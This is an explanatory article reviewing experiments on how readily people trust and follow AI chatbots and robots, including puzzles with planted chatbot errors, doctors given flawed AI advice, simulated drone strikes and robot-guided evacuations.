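Research on human-likeness gives conflicting results. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered a trivia question, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less they changed their answers. This is only a correlation, but a second experiment compared a humanlike voice agent with a robotic one on moral choices, such as what to do after a restaurant charges too little. People liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one.

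In the third experiment, people played a game in which each side could cooperate or betray the other. Over time they cooperated less with a humanlike agent, but their cooperation with a robotic one held steady. In the last experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Georgia Tech links the pattern to automation bias, meaning that people see machines as more objective than humans. A machine that seems human may therefore seem less objective.

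Castelo and colleagues, however, found that making an algorithm seem more human could increase reliance on it. In their stock-index experiment, some participants read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. This raised reliance from 0.22 to 0.36 among people who had read that feelings drive share prices, but hardly changed it (0.41 and 0.40) among those who had read that prices depend on numbers.

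The type of task does not explain the conflict. Human-likeness helped when forecasting seemed subjective, but the robotic agent had more influence on the moral choices, which were also subjective. Danger does not clearly explain it either, since neither kind of agent did well in the driving simulation, the riskiest setting.

A visible body might affect how readily people accept a machine's guidance. Neuroscience News reports on virtual reality research in which participants changed their moral judgements to match those of a group of avatars in 30% of cases when they thought humans controlled the avatars, and in 26% when they thought AI did. The machines had nearly as much influence as the people when both had similar bodies. But the research didn't include machines without bodies, so it can't show that the body made the difference. Evacuation experiments, in which a robot leads people out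 of a building, involve both a body and danger, so if people follow humanoid robots more readily there, that would not contradict results from quizzes and voice agents.

The best explanation may be that "humanlike" meant different things in the two studies. Castelo and colleagues told people about abilities that seemed useful for the task, which gave them a reason to rely on the algorithm. Scott-Sharoni's humanlike agents had a more personable manner, which is not evidence that an answer is right. This would fit the finding that praise and emojis did not make a chatbot more persuasive.

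### What people assume about themselves and machines

People who are sure of their own judgement may rely on a machine less, like the experienced forecasters whom Logg and colleagues studied.

*Personalized to Persuade* found that participants who said they were more familiar with AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but were more likely to follow it. They may have used its arguments while doubting its general ability, or they may have overrated their own skill at judging it. Agreeable people, by contrast, reported more trust in the chatbot but were less likely to turn against the experts. Measuring only trust would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about how both groups would respond to the chatbot's advice.

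People with firm priorities seem less willing to accept an AI's help. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* divided participants into thirds by how strongly they preferred one value to another. The third with the weakest preferences refused to let an AI draft a message 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the third with the strongest.

People also tend to assume that AI finds hard what humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose good mathematicians solve 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while weak ones solve 80% and 30%. You think a stranger is equally likely to be good or weak. If the stranger fails a hard problem, the chance that they are good falls from 50% to

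$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.70} = 30\%$$

If they fail an easy problem, it falls to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.20} \approx 5\%$$

Treating failure on an easy problem as a worse sign than other failures makes sense with people, but not with a machine whose mistakes are unrelated to what humans find easy.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT with people on 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5 model, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

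The same belief can lead people to use a machine too much. In another experiment, participants handed 60 maths problems one at a time to a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. But someone who judges the AI as they would a person, and sees it beat humans at hard problems, will conclude that it is better at easy ones too.

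At the end, participants chose whether humans or the AI should do ten problems of each of two types. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% gave it every problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Human-likeness increased reliance here, but on problems that humans did better. Giving everything to the AI would still produce about 13.2 right answers out of 20, fairly close to the 14.4 for the best policy and more than the 10.1 for giving everything to humans.

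Projection, or judging a machine as if it were a person, can also drive people away. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. After seeing the strange mistakes, 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly 6 people and 15. These numbers are too small to show how large the effect on use is, but the difference is in the same direction as for link requests.

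### What other people think

A person may trust a machine and still avoid it because of how using it looks to others. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research by Shaffer and colleagues in which people preferred doctors who did not consult algorithms before making a medical decision. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid a diagnostic program, or to use it out of the patient's sight. Colleagues might see the same behaviour as laziness or as good practice, but the experiments described here did not measure their reactions.

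Social pressure can also lead people to accept a machine's guidance. Su cites research in which people relied more on an algorithm when they saw signs that others trusted it. Asking a human can also be socially awkward, as it was for the students who found experts hard to approach. If people copy those around them, acceptance in a workplace could start slowly and then spread fast, because each new user makes the next one less conspicuous.

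### Evidence about speed

How much people relied on a machine depended on how they saw the task and whether they could adjust the output. Supportive wording raised emotional trust, and flattery raised trust and the intention to return, but there is no clear evidence that either made people follow advice more. Whether any of these factors makes people accept guidance sooner is a separate question, and the closest evidence concerns control.

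In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method assigned by the researchers. Some had to use a model's forecasts unchanged, and others could adjust them. They then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. This time, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to rely on it completely, compared with 12% of those who had had to use them unchanged. Having some control at the start seems to have made people more willing to give it up later, even after they had learned about the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2015 that seeing an algorithm's errors usually puts people off using it.

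Another possible explanation is that the people with no say overrated their own judgement, because they made no forecasts and so got no feedback on it. Two rounds in one session also can't show how fast acceptance grows over weeks.

Riva and colleagues found that a machine's advice can still influence people when they no longer see it. When participants estimated the number of dots a third time, without seeing anyone else's answers, their estimates were on average 35 dots above their first ones if the AI had guessed high, and 16 above if it had guessed low. This doesn't show that they would accept the AI's next answer more quickly. Flattery could speed acceptance by bringing people back more often, but Cheng and colleagues measured only the intention to return.

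The claim that human projection delays the adoption of AI comes from a theoretical model. Dreyfuss and Raux modelled a firm that assumes tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI, while the technology improves over time. The firm adopts AI later than it should because it judges AI by a single level of ability and will not use it for only the tasks it already does well. Once the firm does adopt AI, the same mistaken belief leads it to use AI for tasks that people still do better.

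## How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. It is hard to detect when the machine is usually right, because people who never check give nearly the same answers as people who always check. Researchers therefore make the machine give wrong answers at points chosen in advance and count how often people accept those answers.

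### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

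People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong, including puzzles where they didn't consult it. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

People followed the chatbot's wrong answer in 79.8% of consultations, but this overstates how often it misled them, because many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 percentage points. If a wrong chatbot did harm only when people consulted it, which they did on 52.8% of these puzzles, it caused about 27 additional wrong answers per 100 consultations (14.3/0.528).

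Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender", and contrast it with using a tool to support one's own reasoning. Across their three experiments, people followed the chatbot in 73.2% of the consultations where it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. But they did not observe how hard people were thinking, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

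The theory behind the term treats AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that this framework faces significant challenges and prefer their own. The experimental results don't depend on which framework is right.

People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) followed them less often. But the researchers asked about trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected how much people said they trusted it.

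### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested 485 people and gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Hurrying made people less accurate, but it didn't make them consult the chatbot more often. In an analysis of all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and when the AI was right, and by 11.3 points when the AI was wrong. It did not detectably change how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

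The third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback together. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

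| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped people at least as much when they had no chatbot. With a wrong chatbot, people who received both therefore still scored 18.7 points lower than they did alone, compared with 11.7 points lower for people who received neither. The difference between these gaps is uncertain because the scores for working alone come from one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the harm went away. The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

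### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can avoid some wrong answers by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

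The researchers designed the questions to make the AI fail. They asked about details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. Some leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were often right on five of the six questions. The experiments therefore measure how people react to wrong advice, not how often AI is wrong.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the share they declined fell from 44% to 3%. In the third experiment, which also measured accuracy and confidence, access to AI reduced right answers from 28% to 10% among people with no money at stake, while their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, right answers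 would not have fallen, so some must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

Other participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. This made them a little more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without payment, and got 17% right instead of 10%. They still declined to answer only 2% of the time.

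In the next experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the payment before every question. People with AI then declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment, and people without AI declined 41% of the time, up from 32%. The researchers found no detectable difference in the effect of payment between the two groups, though they had predicted that access to AI would weaken it. Payment still did little to reduce the harm. At these rates, people with AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions and people without it about 3 cents.

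Removing the choice to consult the AI made little difference. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the time without payment and 7% with it. People without AI declined 35% and 39% of the time.

### Random advice about targets and faces

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested whether people would be more careful if mistakes seemed deadly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the researchers first showed participants images of civilians, including children, and the aftermath of a drone strike. In a simulated drone mission, participants then saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One picture returned without its symbol, and they had to identify the missing symbol. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered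 again, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with people at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% of the time in the second (423 people). On those trials, accuracy fell between their first and final answers, from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. When the robot agreed with them, they almost never changed their minds.

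The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no detectably greater effect than the same robot on a screen, and even a box-like machine that gave its opinion only in text changed people's minds in 65.1% of cases. These robots only offered an opinion, unlike a robot that leads people in an evacuation.

People may resist a machine's advice more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But participants were describing their own reasoning, and the drone participants might also have denied following blindly.

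Random advice did less damage in an experiment reported in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026). In it, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. People who thought the guidance came from an AI agreed with it, on average, on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. The results for guidance labelled as human were similar, at 30.2 and 16.7.

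Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was right. But people can match guidance without using it. Earlier participants, who had no guidance, judged 67% of faces correctly. At that rate, someone who ignored the guidance would match it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong. The AI guidance therefore seems to have changed about four answers for the better and five for the worse, which gives no sign that people could tell good guidance from bad. Their overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as without guidance.

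People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones when they had AI guidance, but not when they had human guidance. People also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experts have a better chance of spotting an error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's original recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according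 to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These scores appear to average all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

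Every doctor in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't separate two effects behind the gap. Doctors with flawed advice missed the help that good advice gave the others, and the errors may also have led them away from diagnoses they would have made alone. The second effect did appear in a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, where wrong AI support lowered their accuracy below its unaided level. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy.

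The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

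Doctors may be no safer with human advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. As in the experiment with faces, people seem vulnerable to wrong advice in general, so some of what researchers call automation bias may not be specific to machines.

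### Why people go along with it

The best-supported explanation is that people check less. Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong puzzle answers that people rejected, so many people could catch these errors but normally didn't. In the last two experiments with film questions, payment didn't improve accuracy among people without AI, who got about 27% right either way, but it raised accuracy among people with AI from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%, respectively. Payment can't have taught anyone about films, so some people with AI probably could have answered correctly on their own but had accepted the AI's answer instead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also cites research in which automation bias grew as outputs became harder to verify.

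Another possible cause is anchoring, in which the first answer people encounter pulls their later judgement towards it. It could have affected participants who saw the AI's answer to a film question before forming their own. It would also fit the experiment by Riva and colleagues in which an AI's estimate of a number of dots still influenced people after the estimate had disappeared from view. But anchoring can't explain the drone results, because those participants gave their own answer before they heard the robot's, and anchoring should have held them to it.

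Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent AI answers lower people's threshold for responding, so that they need to feel less sure before they give an answer. The near disappearance of "I don't know" fits this idea, but a simpler possibility is that the AI only made people think they knew more. Someone who answers whenever they feel at least 50% sure will start answering if the AI raises their confidence from 30% to 76%, even though their threshold hasn't moved. Average confidence rose by about this much in the film experiment.

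People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a registration of a trial with ChatGPT, lists diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias. None of the experiments above tested this cause. Testing it would require varying who has to answer for a mistake.

People who reversed their initial judgement in the first drone experiment had been less confident in it (48.9 out of 100, compared with 66.0 for those who kept theirs). People who rated the robot as more intelligent also reversed more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not only out of deference to authority.

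### Is it a mistake to follow a good adviser?

Anyone who follows a usually accurate adviser will sometimes follow it into an error, and this can still be the best policy. In the first puzzle experiment, access to a right chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points and access to a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If the chatbot is right on a share $p$ of the puzzles, and people keep using it in the same way, their accuracy changes by

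$$25.2p - 14.3(1-p)$$

percentage points. The result is positive whenever $p$ is above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore improved accuracy by about 5 points, and one that was right 95% of the time would improve it by about 23.

Whether it is reasonable to follow a machine's advice depends on what people know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly when they followed the AI on film questions, because its answers were usually wrong. But the participants had no reason to suspect that researchers had picked the questions to make the AI fail. Someone who has had good answers from chatbots all month could reasonably expect a good answer about the colour of a uniform.

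The drone participants also had little to go on, because nobody told them which answers were right. Their best clue was that the robot disagreed with them about six times in 12. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot 90%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on

$$0.72 \times 0.10 + 0.28 \times 0.90 \approx 32\%$$

of trials, or about four in 12. Few people could tell a random robot from an excellent one by noticing two extra disagreements. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent in the first place. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.9.

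Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. In an interview reported in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw said it can make reasoning faster and more accurate, and that the key issue is calibration.

This defence of following a machine works less well when an answer is easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, they cost $1.20 together, which takes a few seconds to work out. A good track record is a reason to skip a laborious check, but not such a quick one. People also do not generally give advice too much weight. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers of varying quality and made less use of it than they could have.

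### Planted errors and ordinary use

Planting errors in a machine's advice lets researchers estimate how often people follow it when it is wrong. The harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the machine is wrong and whether people would have got those cases right without it.

A trial of an AI that diagnoses lung disease from tissue samples shows how much this matters. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that doctors made with the AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and in 93 of those 120 (78%) the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis. That rate is close to the 79.8% in the first puzzle experiment. But in 81 of the 93 cases, the doctor had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong with the AI's help, while 477 went from wrong to right.

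The AI's real errors fell mostly on cases that doctors also got wrong. Researchers who plant errors can put them on cases that people would otherwise get right, where wrong advice does the most harm. But experiments where the machine is often wrong may underestimate how readily people follow a rare mistake, because frequent errors give them more reason to stay alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that the mammogram figures can't be applied directly to practice.

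Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, also studied errors that an AI made on its own. They gave 46 doctors questions about skin disease, then showed them the AI's answers with links to medical sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

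When a doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. When the doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of cases. Schemmer and colleagues proposed these two measures. Here they sum to about 1.29, compared with about 1 for random switching, so the doctors had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

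Doctors who were right at first were more likely to keep their answer when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one source supported the AI. Chanda and colleagues had required them to rate every source, so the doctors who gave up a right answer had looked at the evidence first.

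## Do people obey a machine that gives orders?

A fire alarm is a simple machine that gives an order, and people often disobey it. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) cites research showing that people often stay in a building when the alarm sounds, and sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach a more familiar entrance. Wagner (2021) notes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation of the World Trade Center after the 1993 bombing.

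Engineers hope that robots can improve evacuations by finding people and leading them out. Researchers have staged emergencies to test whether people will follow a robot's directions. Participants face no punishment for refusing.

### A mock fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them what the experiment was about. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

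While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. The other 16 took part in smaller tests of different failures. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two of the six people squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (R&D World, 2016) reports the totals Robinette gave for all 42 people, from which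 the results for the remaining ten can be calculated.

| Test | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot points to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other failures | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

These groups are small. Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. If a share $q$ of all such people would refuse to follow it, the chance that none of 13 refuses is

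$$(1-q)^{13}$$

which is still about 5% when $q$ is 0.21. Perhaps a fifth of people would refuse a robot that had just got lost, and the experiment would have had a fair chance of missing it only if the true share were lower than that. It does rule out what the researchers had expected, which was that people would generally stop following a robot that had proved unreliable.

Following the robot may not have been a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, and Gizmodo points out that people may have thought the robot was programmed to choose the best exit. A reader commenting on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a blog post by Bruce Schneier, argued that because the robot was labeled as being for emergencies, its failure to find a conference room was weak evidence about how it would perform in a fire. The commenter thought the researchers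 should have staged two emergencies and let the robot mislead people in the first.

The dark room is a better test because the robot's instruction was plainly bad. Only two of the six people did what the robot told them, though Robinette and colleagues stress that most did not leave safely by the way they had come in. Some waited beside the robot, which would also be dangerous in a real fire but looks more like confusion than obedience. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

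### Past the exit in virtual reality

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that a staged emergency, such as a fire, must be convincing to produce reliable data, but people may then panic and hurt themselves. They therefore moved their experiments to virtual reality (VR), where people see a simulated building through a headset.

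People seem to behave much the same way in a virtual reality (VR) evacuation as in a physical drill. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical experiment in VR. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a room and were reading an article when a fire alarm went off. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of the nearby ones they knew. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were similar in both versions. This makes VR a good substitute for a mock fire, but neither version put participants in danger.

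A team led by the University of California, Merced, published a much larger VR experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. About 300 students took part, according to the South Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍 [Hong], 2026). The simulation began in a copy of the real laboratory, including the red stapler on the desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard screams and breaking glass.

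The robot took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistakes, then announced an emergency and told participants to follow it. Hong reports that 59% followed it towards the flames or gunfire, passing a safe exit or hiding place on the way. The share was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that did not look human. When the robot switched itself off instead of giving instructions, every participant fled or hid. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also reports that nearly three in five followed the robot.

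*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the shooting scenario. The team tried to rule out innocent reasons for following the robot. For example, people who play computer games may assume they have to follow the guide for the story to continue. The robot therefore told participants that they could go anywhere and use any visible exit. It also gave them two minutes to explore while it followed them, and asked them to lead it out of the first building by whichever exit they liked.

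The robot made its two mistakes in a second building. A gunman then opened fire, a bystander died in view of the participant, and a nearby window shattered. The participant could hide behind a large whiteboard. The robot gave a series of bad instructions. It first told the participant to hide, even though there were exits nearby, and finally told them to head for a distant exit close to the gunman. By then, the participant had seen several people escape through the nearer exits.

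In this version, a separate group of participants saw the robot switch itself off. If the 2026 experiment kept that arrangement, the comparison is strong evidence that the robot's instructions sent people towards danger, because people without instructions recognized the threat and knew how to respond. The comparison also addresses a doubt about the mock fire, where nobody had tested what people would do without a robot.

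The gap between the two robots is less certain. If about 100 people met each one, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The gap is consistent with a statement by Colin Holbrook, who runs the laboratory, in UC Merced's *How I AI* that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. But appearance mattered little in earlier drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, where the robots gave only an opinion. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors make people more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially an expressive one.

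A robot can also endanger people by telling them to stay where they are. In another experiment that Holbrook describes, over half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to.

### Would they obey a person more?

Neither the mock fire nor the 2023 version of the VR experiment had a human guide, and people might have followed a confident stranger just as readily. Humans also give bad instructions in emergencies. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told people who were leaving to return to their desks.

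Experiments modelled on those of the psychologist Stanley Milgram have compared obedience to a robot with obedience to a person. In the 1960s, Milgram had an experimenter order people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and many continued despite their own objections. Cormier and colleagues (2013) and Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2016) replaced the shocks with a tedious task, which is much less distressing, and had a robot or a person order participants to carry on when they wanted to stop. In the 2013 experiment, participants obeyed the person more than the robot, but the robot got some of them to continue.

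Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) studied unethical instructions from supervisors at work and also found that people obeyed an AI less than a human.

Both results seem to conflict with the evacuation experiments because the orders were of different kinds. A participant who is bored by a task or troubled by an instruction has a reason to refuse. Someone in a smoky hallway wants to get out and thinks the robot may know how, so its command is closer to advice. A machine could therefore be good at convincing people that it knows the way but still often fail to make them do something they object to.

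People do not always follow robots in evacuations, either. Wagner describes a test by other researchers in which a physical robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance, compared with 100% in the mock fire. One possible reason is that people who evacuate with others can follow the crowd, whereas each volunteer in the mock fire was alone with the robot. For a building's safety officer, having only 12% of people follow a robot to the right exit could be as serious a problem as having 59% follow it to the wrong one.

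### The robot, the researcher and the smoke

The researchers guessed that the robot had become an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. Wagner, who worked on the mock fire, said that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. Hong reports that in the VR experiment, people who generally liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger. This suggests that people's view of the machine affected whether they followed it, and that they were not simply obeying any voice.

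*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated evacuation in which a robot's directions differed from the way the crowd was moving. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. They seem to have wanted a reason to believe the robot, though they might have accepted a poor one. If they had obeyed purely out of deference, an explanation should have made little difference.

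The authority may also have come from the researchers. An experimenter had asked the volunteers in the mock fire to follow the robot to the conference room, and another commenter on Schneier's post suggested that the robot stood in for that person. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that Robinette and colleagues themselves suggested the volunteers may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

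Participants were free to explore in VR, which makes it less likely that they followed the robot because of the experimenter's authority, but doesn't rule it out. The robot itself told them they could go anywhere, and they had met it in the laboratory as part of the research team's equipment. Researchers could test this by having some participants come across the robot by chance, without an experimenter introducing it. If far fewer of them followed it, much of the obedience would be due to the experimenter's authority.

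Stress is a third possible explanation. The UC Merced team argues that extreme stress narrows what people notice and consider, and strengthens an instinct to stay close to others, which becomes dangerous when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. In a virtual experiment that Wagner describes, a robot that accompanied people to the exit persuaded significantly more of them than a chain of robots that each pointed the way to the next. This fits the idea of companionship, but there is also a practical explanation, since people are less likely to lose sight of a robot they are walking behind than to miss the next one down a corridor.

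Calmer experiments also support the role of stress. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a simulated evacuation in which people chose whether to use a robot as a guide through a virtual maze. In a navigation task with two rounds, Robinette found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. Georgia Tech Research Institute also reports that, unlike in the mock fire, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

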